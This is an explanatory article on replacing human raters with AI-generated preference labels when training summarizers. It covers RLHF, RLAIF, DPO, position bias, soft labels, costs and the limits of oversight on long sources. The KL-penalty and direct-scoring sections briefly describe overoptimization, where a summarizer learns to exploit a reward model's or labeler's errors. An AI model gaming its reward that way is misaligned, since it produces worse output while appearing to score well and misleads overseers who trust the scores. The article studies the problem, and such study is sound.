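# AI-generated preference labels in place of human raters in training summarizers

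## Why would anyone replace the people who rate summaries?

A summarizer is a language model that turns a long text into a short one. Developers can train it on examples of good summaries. They can also have a person, called a rater, read a text and two summaries of it and choose the better summary. Each recorded choice is a preference label, and the model learns from these labels to write more like the preferred summaries. Since 2023, a second language model, called an AI labeler, has often made the choice instead. Training on raters' labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and training on a model's labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). AI feedback is popular, though the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown.

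### How raters' choices train a summarizer

The method of training summarizers on preference labels was first developed with human raters, and nearly all of it stayed the same when AI labels replaced theirs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They had become dissatisfied with ROUGE, the standard automatic score, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they compared summaries from their best models, the one people preferred had the higher ROUGE score only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

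The team used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often add a one- or two-line summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). From about three million such posts, the team kept 123,169, all with an author's summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Longer summaries tend to win comparisons because they cover more, so the team kept the range of lengths narrow to limit that effect. About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The task was to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that would convey the post to someone who saw only the summary.

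The team first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the posters' own summaries to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline. Raters then compared pairs of summaries from the baseline, later models and the original posters. A rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the post, then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The released data contain 64,832 of these comparisons.

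Some choices are hard even with a text this short. In one post, a woman planning her wedding, whose mother left when she was 14, fears that she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but it includes something she never wrote, that she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four raters chose the broader summary and three the accurate one. The first falls short on faithfulness (whether the source supports everything in the summary) and the second on coverage (whether the summary includes what matters), and raters have to weigh one against the other to give a single preference label.

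The comparisons go into a reward model, a copy of the SFT baseline with an extra output layer that returns one number, the score. For each comparison, training lowers this quantity:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the post, y_w is the summary the rater preferred (w for winner), and y_l is the one the rater rejected (l for loser). The reward model's score for summary y of post x is r(x, y). The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so σ of the difference in scores serves as the predicted probability that the rater would choose the winner. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss is 2.13 if the winner scores two points lower, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. The formula uses only the difference between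 scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon's team set it so that the posters' own summaries averaged zero.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the summarizer so that high-scoring summaries become more likely, over a million rounds. The reward that the algorithm tries to raise is the score minus a penalty:

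R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The symbols π_RL(y | x) and π_SFT(y | x) are the probabilities that the summarizer in training and the SFT baseline, respectively, assign to summary y for post x. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty and was 0.05 in the main runs. The logarithm of π_RL/π_SFT, averaged over the summarizer's own output, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is usually called the "KL penalty". The final model, with 6.7 billion parameters, ended at a divergence of 14, so the penalty reduced its reward by 0.7 points on average. This is a noticeable but acceptable reduction, about equal to the gap in score at which the reward model predicts a two-to-one preference. The penalty keeps the summaries varied and close to the kind that the reward model saw in training. Further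 from that kind, the scores stop tracking quality, and continued training to raise them makes the summaries worse, which is called overoptimization.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from the length of their summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for these models by about five points, but raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

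### What the labels cost

Those comparisons took thousands of labeler hours, which is nearly two minutes per comparison even if "thousands" means only two thousand. Quality control added to the expense. Earlier work on the same method had ended with summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers did not, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. A majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' choices more often than one labeler did, but the team usually bought only one label per pair so that it could label more pairs. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

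More detailed judgments cost far more. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the AI-labeled dataset FeedSum, puts the price of detailed human labels for 2,025 summaries at over $30,000, or about $15 a summary. Those labels come from the *UniSumEval* benchmark (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) and were expensive because they required so many judgments. Three annotators checked each of 8,133 summary sentences for factual errors, and three judged each of 2,673 candidate "key facts", short statements of what a good summary ought to contain. Annotators then checked 101,013 pairings of a key fact with a summary sentence to see which facts the summaries included. The annotators were crowdworkers paid 50% more than the US minimum wage.

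The usual figure for the price of AI labels comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, who estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that one label on the Reddit data cost $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Each call to the labeling model takes 830 tokens of input (instructions, post and two summaries) and returns 61 tokens of reasoning. Each pair needs two calls, with the summaries in opposite order, because models tend to favor one position. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, so the two calls cost 5.7 cents. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words for human labeling, so a post with two summaries, at 304 words, cost about 67 cents.

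At those rates, labeling all 64,832 of the OpenAI comparisons would cost about $43,000 with human raters and $3,900 with a model. The ratio is accurate only to an order of magnitude, because the Google team left out the cost of training annotators, the premium for experts and the work of setting up the model. It also used GPT-4's price, although the labels in its own experiments came from Google's PaLM 2.

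The 2023 price of GPT-4 is also long out of date. Prices differ between models and change often, so a formula is more useful than any one figure. A label costs twice the price of one call, which is input tokens times input price plus output tokens times output price. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the Reddit label costs 0.7 cents. But many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and 2,000 tokens of it in each call would raise the cost to 6.5 cents, slightly more than in 2023.

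The length of the source text changes the cost calculation much more than price does. A source of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a fairly short novel or a long official report.

| Cost of one preference label | Reddit post | 100,000-token source |
|---|---|---|
| Rater, at Google Cloud's 2023 rate | $0.67 | about $165 |
| AI labeler, at GPT-4's 2023 price | $0.06 | about $6 |
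| AI labeler, at the supposed $3 and $15 per million tokens | $0.007 | about $0.60 |

The version of GPT-4 sold at the 2023 price accepted only about 8,000 tokens, so its entry for the long source is included only for scale. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need five hours to read the long source in the right-hand column before choosing. Labeling a dataset as large as OpenAI's, with a new source of that length for every comparison, would take about 160 years of full-time reading.

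### Expensive raters and raters who cannot read the source

For Reddit posts, an AI labeler saves money on work that people can also do, so its labels are easy to check. A developer can buy 500 human labels for about $335 at the rate above and count how often the AI labeler picks the same summary, or train one summarizer on each kind of label and ask people whose summaries they prefer. If the AI labeler does poorly, the developer can go back to paying human raters.

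None of this is available when the raters cannot do the job. A source may be too long for paid raters to read carefully, or it may be a medical paper that they can read in full without being able to tell whether the summary reports the finding correctly. There is then no trustworthy human label to compare with the AI label, and no better option to use instead. Good results on Reddit posts give some reason for hope, but they come from cases in which people could check the summaries.

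Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI output that people cannot reliably check unaided. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate a model's output, and suggested training other systems to help with the evaluation. They thought their own task, summarization, did not have this problem. They wrote that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because "one simply has to read the original article".

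Asking people to judge summaries is reasonable when the source is a news article, but much harder when it is a 300-page report, because the rater has to do the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are harder to catch than false claims. A suspicious rater can pick out a false claim and search the source for support, but only someone who knows the source will notice what the summary left out. A rater who has skimmed the source, or not read it at all, can still say which of two fluent paragraphs sounds better, and that label looks the same in the dataset as one based on careful reading.

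People may struggle to rate summaries of long texts without help. UniSumEval's sources run up to 10,462 words, and its annotators agreed with one another less on the long ones. The researchers therefore highlighted the passages most similar to the sentence under review and showed annotators a language model's verdict on that sentence, with its reasons. In a test of these aids on fact checking, agreement between annotators (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.28 with highlights alone, 0.55 with the model's verdict added and 0.63 with the reasons as well. The annotators overruled about 19% of the errors that the model had flagged. Still, a judgment that a person makes with a model's answer on the screen is a human label in a weaker sense than the ones on Reddit posts. In later work on whole books, OpenAI instead had people judge summaries of passages short enough to read.

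### Where AI feedback came from

AI preference labels were first used in this way to train a chat assistant, not a summarizer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels of harm. They gave both of the reasons above: AI supervision might be more efficient than collecting human feedback, and AI systems already matched or exceeded people at some tasks, so overseeing them would require other methods. They said such oversight could work only if the supervising model's abilities kept pace with those of the model it supervised, and only if the supervisor itself stayed true to its developers' intentions. They also warned that AI supervision would further automate decisions and might obscure them.

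Their procedure, the first RLAIF system, used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness and left the rest of RLHF unchanged. The assistant produced two answers to a prompt designed to elicit harmful ones. A separate language model received the conversation, both answers and one of 16 written principles, picked at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it assigned to the two answers became the preference label. The team made 182,831 harmlessness labels this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both.

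Crowdworkers judged the RLAIF assistant more harmless than an earlier kind that had learned from human labels of harm. But the labels were not the only difference between the two, because the RLAIF assistant was fine-tuned on its own corrected answers before reinforcement learning, while the earlier kind started from a plain pretrained model. Crowdworkers had also tended to reward evasive replies when the human labels of harm were collected, whereas those in the final test were instructed to prefer replies that were not evasive. It is therefore impossible to tell from these results how much of the improvement came from the AI labels. Lee and colleagues at Google gave the lack of a direct comparison between human and AI labels as the reason for their own study, which included summarizing Reddit posts as one of its three tasks.

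## How does a model produce a preference label, and how does a summarizer learn from it?

An AI labeler answers the same question as a human rater, but gives its answer as a pair of probabilities. A developer can record only which summary has the higher probability, or keep both numbers as a soft label. The soft label [0.60, 0.40], for example, records a mild preference for the first summary. Lee and colleagues kept both numbers when they labeled Reddit posts, and tried two ways of training a summarizer with their labeler. A third method, direct preference optimization, came from research on human labels but also works with AI labels.

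### From prompt to probabilities

The labeler in the team's main experiments was PaLM 2 L, the large version of Google's PaLM 2. It had learned to follow instructions in general but had no special training in judging summaries. Its prompt opens with a preamble that describes a good summary as a shorter text with the essence of the original, and then defines four standards:

- Coherence means that the summary is easy to understand on its own and free of English errors.
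- Accuracy is another name for faithfulness, and it also rules out summaries that mislead.
- Coverage includes keeping the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice, as well as its main information.
- Overall quality takes in the other three and anything else that seems important. If it is hard to find ways to improve the summary, its overall quality is good.

The preamble gives no weights for its criteria, so for a pair like the two wedding-dress summaries, the model has to weigh accuracy against coverage itself, as the raters did.

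The prompt then gives the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2, followed by an instruction to consider the four standards and explain which summary is better. The model writes a short rationale. The team adds this rationale to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", so that the natural next token is "1" or "2".

The model's rationale can include a false reason even when its label is reasonable. In one of the team's examples, the poster is afraid that a girlfriend who has not yet started college will meet someone else there. The first summary refers clumsily to her "lack of college graduation". The model chooses the second summary, and its rationale includes the false criticism that the first describes her as having graduated. The second summary does read better, and only the label goes into the training data.

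The team does not ask the model to write out its choice. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the two tokens. Suppose that "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.70 and 0.30. Models report these probabilities as logarithms, so the team uses the softmax function, which does the same calculation:

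P(1) = exp(ℓ₁) / [exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂)]

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2".

The resulting 0.70 comes from the model's next-token probabilities, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the share of raters who would choose the first summary. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which also used PaLM 2 L as its labeler, reports that soft labels on popular preference datasets, including the Reddit one, cluster between 0.95 and 1 for the preferred summary. Human raters often agree less than that, as when they split four to three over the wedding-dress summaries.

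### Position bias

The order of the two summaries affects which one the model chooses, though it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues showed the model each pair twice, swapping the summaries the second time, and counted how often it chose the same position both times, which meant choosing a different summary. PaLM 2 L did this for 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S for 21%, and the smallest version, PaLM 2 XS, for 56%.

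A labeler that chose at random would also pick the same position twice half the time, but it would favor neither position, whereas each of these models strongly favored one. When PaLM 2 L picked the same position twice, it picked the first 94% of the time, while S and XS picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. A developer therefore cannot correct the bias by assuming that every model favors the first position. The team tested only pairs on which a rater had expressed high confidence, so the bias is probably worse on close calls.

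To offset the bias, the team runs the whole procedure in both orders and averages the results. If summary A gets 0.70 when it comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the average is 0.60 and the label is [0.60, 0.40]. This removes the bias exactly if A would get 0.60 without it, because coming first then adds 0.10 and coming second subtracts 0.10. The correction is less exact near the ends of the scale. A summary that would get 0.95 without bias can gain at most 0.05 from coming first but can lose 0.10 from coming second, which makes its average too low.

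Averaging also discards the difference between the two passes. A labeler that scores two summaries equally in both orders produces the label [0.50, 0.50]. A labeler that gives summary A 0.95 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second produces the same label, even though its scores depend almost entirely on the order. A developer who stores the scores from both passes can tell these cases apart and either send the second kind to a human rater or drop it.

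Swapping the order of the summaries does not correct a bias that depends on the summaries themselves. For example, a labeler that overrates long summaries will overrate them in either order.

### Training a reward model on soft labels

The first way to use the labels is the one that Stiennon and colleagues used with human labels: train a reward model on them, then train the summarizer to raise its score. The loss for human labels assumes that one summary simply won, so soft labels need a more general version, called cross-entropy:

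−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

Here p is the probability the label assigns to summary A, and d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the gap between the scores the reward model gives the two summaries. If p is 1, the second term disappears and the formula is the same as for human labels.

If the label is [0.60, 0.40] and the reward model scores A higher by 0.2, the model predicts a σ(0.2), or about 55%, chance that A wins, slightly less than the label's 60%. The loss is 0.6 × 0.598 + 0.4 × 0.798, or about 0.678. It is smallest when the prediction equals the label, which happens at a gap of log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.405. Training on this pair therefore widens the gap until it reaches 0.405.

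| Score gap in favor of A | Loss with soft label [0.60, 0.40] | Loss with hard label [1, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.678 | 0.598 |
| 0.405 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 1.618 | 0.018 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the preference is slight. The soft label instead gives a higher loss at a gap of 2 than at no gap.

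The reward model in these experiments started as PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the labeler. Lee and colleagues point out that training it on the labeler's preferences is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. This also makes a large labeler practical, because it is used only before reinforcement learning begins, and the small model does all the scoring after that.

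Reinforcement learning then works as it does with human labels, including the KL penalty. The summarizer writes with some randomness so that it tries different wordings, and a separate network, the value model, estimates the expected score. If the expected score is 0.9 and the summary scores 1.2, the algorithm makes the summary's tokens more likely, scaling the update in proportion to the difference of 0.3. If the summary scores 0.6, the algorithm makes its tokens less likely.

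### Scoring summaries directly

As training changes the summarizer, its summaries become less like those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. A developer can fix it by periodically labeling the summarizer's latest output and training a new reward model, but this takes a lot of time.

Their alternative, direct RLAIF, has no reward model. Each time the summarizer writes a summary during training, the AI labeler receives the post and that one summary, with instructions to score it from 1 ("awful") to 10 ("perfect"). The team again uses the probabilities of the possible answers and calculates their weighted average:

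s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

P(i) is the probability of the score i, after rescaling so that the ten probabilities sum to one. Suppose the labeler gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The average is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The team then rescales this average to a range of −1 to 1 and uses it as the reward. If the rescaling is linear, 5.5 becomes zero, and 7.1 becomes (7.1 − 5.5)/4.5, or about 0.36.

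The average separates summaries that would get the same whole-number score. If another summary gets probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the same three scores, its most likely score is also 7, but its average is 6.8 and its reward is 0.29. The algorithm can use that small difference to favor the first summary.

Direct RLAIF avoids staleness because the labeler is a general model that was not trained on the baseline's summaries, so it can judge a new style of summary about as well as an old one. It also scores one summary at a time, so the order of summaries can't bias it. But it still makes mistakes, and the summarizer can learn to exploit them during training.

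Direct scoring also needs far more calls to the labeler. Reinforcement learning ran for eight passes through about 117,000 posts, which comes to more than 900,000 scores at one summary per post per pass. To save computation, the team used PaLM 2 XS as the labeler. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's preference labels. The team suggests that direct scoring avoids reward-model staleness and loses nothing in distillation, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. The labeler's task also differed, since it scored single summaries for direct scoring and compared pairs for the reward model.

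### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the summarizer on preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual goal of RLHF, the highest possible reward after the KL penalty with its weight β. For any reward r, there is an exact formula for the summarizer that does this best:

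π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the baseline's probability for each summary by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the total over all possible summaries of the post, makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is of little direct use, because there are far too many possible summaries to calculate Z(x). But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

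r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the post, so it is the same for both summaries in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves the score gap

d = β log[π(A | x)/π_SFT(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x)/π_SFT(B | x)]

where π is now the summarizer in training. Every term is a probability that a developer can calculate. If A is the winner, DPO puts this gap into the reward model's loss, −log σ(d), and adjusts the summarizer itself to lower it. This makes A more likely and B less likely, relative to the baseline. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the summarizer currently ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

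With β set to 0.1, a gap of 0.405 means that training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 58. Small changes to each token can produce this large change because a summary's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both summaries have 40 tokens, making each token in A about 5% more likely and each token in B about 5% less likely is enough.

Rafailov's team tested DPO on the human labels for Reddit posts that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. When people compared summaries from the two methods directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. DPO's formula doesn't depend on who picked the preferred summary, so a developer can use AI labels in the same way.

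DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption behind the reward model's loss. Under this model, each summary has a single underlying score, and the chance that it is preferred to another depends only on the gap between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that a separate reward model can be better when the main concern is learning from little data or coping with assumptions that do not hold.

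The original DPO also discards the strength of a soft label, so [0.60, 0.40] counts as a plain win for A. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares two ways to keep this information. Conservative DPO uses the cross-entropy loss above, with DPO's formula for the gap. Geometric DPO multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, which is 1 for a fully certain label, 0.2 for a label of 0.60 and 0 for a tie, so near-ties have little effect on the summarizer.

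The existing Reddit labels were too close to 1 for a useful test, so the researchers made harder pairs by matching winning summaries with new ones from PaLM 2 L. PaLM 2 L then judged the trained summarizers' outputs against its own. Ordinary DPO won 16.9% of comparisons, conservative DPO 17.2% and geometric DPO 19.3%. These differences are small, and because PaLM 2 L also labeled the training pairs, they measure how well each method trained the summarizer to match the labeler's preferences, not whether people would notice an improvement.

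The difference was larger when the researchers trained models to write plans for everyday tasks. Conservative DPO predicted the labels best of the three, but its plans won only 76% of comparisons with PaLM 2 L's, against 83% for ordinary DPO and 85% for geometric DPO. A reward model only has to predict preferences, so it should match a 60–40 label. But a model that writes text usually produces the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and the researchers argue that getting the odds right between two answers does not guarantee that the most likely answer is good.

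DPO has its own staleness problem, because it normally learns from a fixed set of pairs that an earlier model wrote. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one solution, online AI feedback. At each step of training, the current summarizer writes two summaries, an AI labeler chooses one, and DPO learns from that choice. This would be impractical with human raters, because training would have to wait for them at every step.

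Fresh pairs seem to help. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, trained Qwen2-7B to summarize Reddit posts, with the larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the AI labeler. DPO on a fixed set of pairs produced summaries that beat the starting model's 67% of the time, and DPO on fresh pairs raised this to 78%. Three established reinforcement learning algorithms that used the labeler's scores directly as the reward won 73%, 78% and 83% of the time, so the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the freshness of the pairs. GPT-4-Turbo judged all these comparisons, and human raters might have preferred the summaries by a different margin.

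## Do AI labels train a summarizer as good as human labels do?

AI labels worked about as well as human labels for training a summarizer of short Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues trained one summarizer on each kind of label, and people liked the two equally. But the raters could read every post in full, and human judgment also shaped the AI-labeled side of the experiment at several points.

### The comparison

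Both summarizers started from the same SFT baseline, a fine-tuned PaLM 2 XS. For RLHF, the team trained a reward model on the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had released. For RLAIF, the team trained a reward model of the same size on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs of summaries. The RLHF reward model started from the pretrained PaLM 2 XS and the RLAIF reward model from the SFT baseline, because each predicted human choices better from that starting point. Both summarizers then went through the same reinforcement learning.

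Raters then read posts that neither summarizer had trained on and ranked summaries from several models, without ties. Before the ranking, the team deleted stray periods and spaces that the trained models tended to add at the end of their summaries. Three raters ranked each set of responses, and the team collected about 2,000 sets across all its tasks and experiments. The raters' agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 means that all rankings are identical.

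The raters preferred RLAIF summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time and preferred RLHF summaries to the baseline's 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, the raters preferred each half the time. They also preferred both to the posters' own summaries, 79% of the time for RLAIF and 80% for RLHF. If 500 of the 2,000 sets went to the direct comparison, chance could move the result by up to about four points, so the raters could still have a small preference for either method.

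In a separate dialogue task, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the baseline.

### How much of the gain was length?

Reinforcement learning made the summaries longer. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate what raters would have chosen at equal length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the chance that raters would prefer summarizer A from the ratio of A's summary length to B's. They then used the prediction for a ratio of 1.

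Correcting for length reduced RLAIF's win rate over the baseline from 71% to 59%, and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. More than half of each model's lead above 50% was therefore associated with length. Raters may still have had good reason to prefer the longer summaries, because 30 extra characters are enough to add a fact, and the regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding.

The correction also moved the direct comparison from 50% to 47%, slightly in favor of human labels. This is a surprisingly large change for two models whose average lengths differ by 2%, and the method may explain some of it. Suppose that summarizers A and B are equally good, that raters lean toward longer summaries, and that A's summary is twice as long as B's on half of the posts and half as long on the rest. The regression puts the 50% mark at a length ratio of 1.25, midway between 2 and 0.5, so it predicts that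 A wins less than half the time when the summaries are equally long. The 47% is therefore weak evidence that human labels are better.

### Smaller labelers and direct scores

The team also tried a much weaker labeler, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, which is the same size as the summarizer and has a strong position bias. A summarizer trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the large labeler's labels. The difference has a p-value of 0.07, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the labelers were equally good. After correction for length, both win rates are 59%.

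Direct RLAIF, which has no reward model, did better with the same small labeler. It beat the baseline 74% of the time and the same-size RLAIF summarizer 60% of the time, a statistically significant lead.

A further experiment kept PaLM 2 L as the labeler and changed only its prompt, using either the detailed prompt from the main comparison or a short one that essentially asked which summary was better. Raters preferred the summarizer trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time.

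| Comparison (win rate of the first-named) | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF vs. SFT baseline | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF vs. SFT baseline | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF vs. RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Same-size RLAIF vs. SFT baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF vs. SFT baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct RLAIF vs. same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |
| RLAIF with short prompt vs. SFT baseline | 63% | 59% |
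| RLAIF with detailed prompt vs. SFT baseline | 67% | 63% |
| RLAIF with short prompt vs. RLAIF with detailed prompt | 41% | 45% |

The table lists RLAIF with PaLM 2 L and the detailed prompt twice: it beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main comparison but 67% of the time in the prompt experiment. RLHF's results also varied. In an experiment on mixing human and AI labels, it beat the baseline 74% of the time, and its length-corrected win rate was 67%, compared with 61% in the main comparison. The gaps between RLAIF and RLHF in the main comparison are smaller than these differences between experiments, so they are weak evidence that either method is better.

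### How the summaries differed

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves and found that, in many cases, the RLAIF and RLHF models had written nearly the same thing. Where they differed, the RLHF model sometimes added plausible details that were not in the post. In one case, it said a poster with a suspected heart problem was 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The RLAIF model was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. It also ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question the posters had not asked.

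One of the team's examples goes against the general impression. In it, the poster bought a computer from a friend for 5,000 kr and a monitor elsewhere for about 2,000 kr, and an angry mother wants the computer returned. The RLHF summary gives both prices correctly. The RLAIF summary says the computer cost 7,000 kr, but it mentions that part of the money came from a shared family card, which the RLHF summary leaves out.

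To check their impressions, Lee and colleagues had annotators rank summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which model had written each one. The differences were not statistically significant. But with only 70 posts, one model would have to win on at least 44 to reach significance on the usual test, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in faithfulness. The team left a larger check to future work.

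### What the tie shows

The team limited posts to 1,024 tokens, about 770 words, which a rater can read in roughly three minutes. Raters could therefore check each summary against the whole post. This makes the tie between AI and human labels credible, but the team didn't test longer or harder sources.

People also influenced the AI labels by writing the quality standards in the labeler's prompt, which resemble the instructions human annotators usually receive. Lee and colleagues then tried 11 versions of the prompt and kept the one whose labels best matched human labels. The prompt experiment suggests that this choice mattered, since the summarizer trained with the short prompt lost 59% of the time. Their description of RLAIF as an alternative that does not depend on human annotation is true of the training labels, but a developer would still need some human labels to know which prompt to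 use.

A language model also helped select the RLHF summarizer that raters saw, even though that summarizer was trained on human labels. For each summarizer, the team picked four saved versions, or checkpoints, that had earned high rewards on held-out posts. A language model compared their summaries with the baseline's, and the team read about a dozen examples before choosing the final version. Using a language model to help select both summarizers may have made them more alike, though the team chose from only four checkpoints for each.

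A tie can also mean that the test is not sensitive to label quality. Both summarizers started from the same small model, had a KL penalty to keep them close to it, and learned to write longer summaries. Disagreement among the raters also pulls win rates toward 50%. The same-size experiment supports this reading, because using a far less reliable labeler lowered the win rate against the baseline by only three points, and not at all after correction for length. The prompt experiment is evidence against it, since a modest change in the labels produced a clear preference. A direct comparison between summarizers trained with the large and small labelers would have helped, because raters may notice a difference side by side that hardly shows when each model is compared with the weaker baseline.

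The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but found that neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on the baseline after correcting for length. The published ties between the two methods therefore come from tasks where human labels helped.

### Should the labeler have written the summaries instead?

A developer can also have a strong model write summaries, instead of choosing between them, and fine-tune the small model on those. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argues that this simpler method often works as well as training on AI preferences. It attributes the reported gains from AI feedback largely to the use of a weaker model to write the training examples (the teacher) than to judge outputs (the critic). Popular open-source recipes used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic.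 Training on the critic's preferences then helps because the teacher's examples were poor.

One study tested AI preference labels on general instructions, not summaries. The researchers fine-tuned several open models on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them with DPO on preferences from GPT-4 or Claude. The preference step raised win rates by more than 10 points for most of the models. But fine-tuning the same models only on answers from the model that had supplied the preferences, using the same instructions, matched or beat the two-step method in every case. When the same model supplied both the answers and the preferences in the two-step method, the preference step added little or nothing.

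The critic also judged the final answers, with the same prompt it had used for labeling, so no human preferences entered the results. Having the same judge should have favored the models trained on the critic's preferences, but surprisingly they did not win.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the answers the critic gets to compare limit what preference training can achieve. They simulated a choice among 100 answers, with a teacher whose answers mostly ranked around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers ranked around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but only within the range of answers it already produced, so a copy of the teacher still did better. The student could have surpassed the teacher if it had sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile for the critic to prefer.

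The objection may well apply to the Reddit experiment, where the example summaries came from the Reddit users who wrote the posts and the preference labels came from PaLM 2 L. Raters preferred a trained PaLM 2 XS model's summaries to the users' own about 80% of the time, so PaLM 2 L could probably have written better examples too. The experiment did not test a PaLM 2 XS model fine-tuned on PaLM 2 L's summaries of the same posts. Those summaries would also have taken less compute than the labels, because writing one takes a single call with only the post as input.

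If such a model also beat the baseline about 71% of the time, there would be little reason to collect AI preferences for this task. The 50–50 result would still be evidence that a strong model's labels can replace a rater's, even if labeling isn't the best way to use that model, because the RLAIF and RLHF summarizers started from the same baseline and had the same weak examples to overcome.

Sharma and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to human feedback. They suggest that people who write examples in bulk have little reason to write excellent ones, but can still recognize a better answer. Reddit summaries fit this description well, since the users who wrote them had no instructions and no pay.

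The same-size result rules out one version of the objection, that all of the gain came from a large model passing its ability down to a small one. The labeler was no larger than the summarizer, yet its summarizer won 68% of the time. But the objection only requires the critic to be better than the teacher, and instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS may still have been better at judging summaries than Reddit users were at writing them. The Google team's helpful-dialogue task is a closer test because the labeler and the starting model were the same checkpoint. Raters preferred the model trained with direct RLAIF to that starting model 66% of the time.

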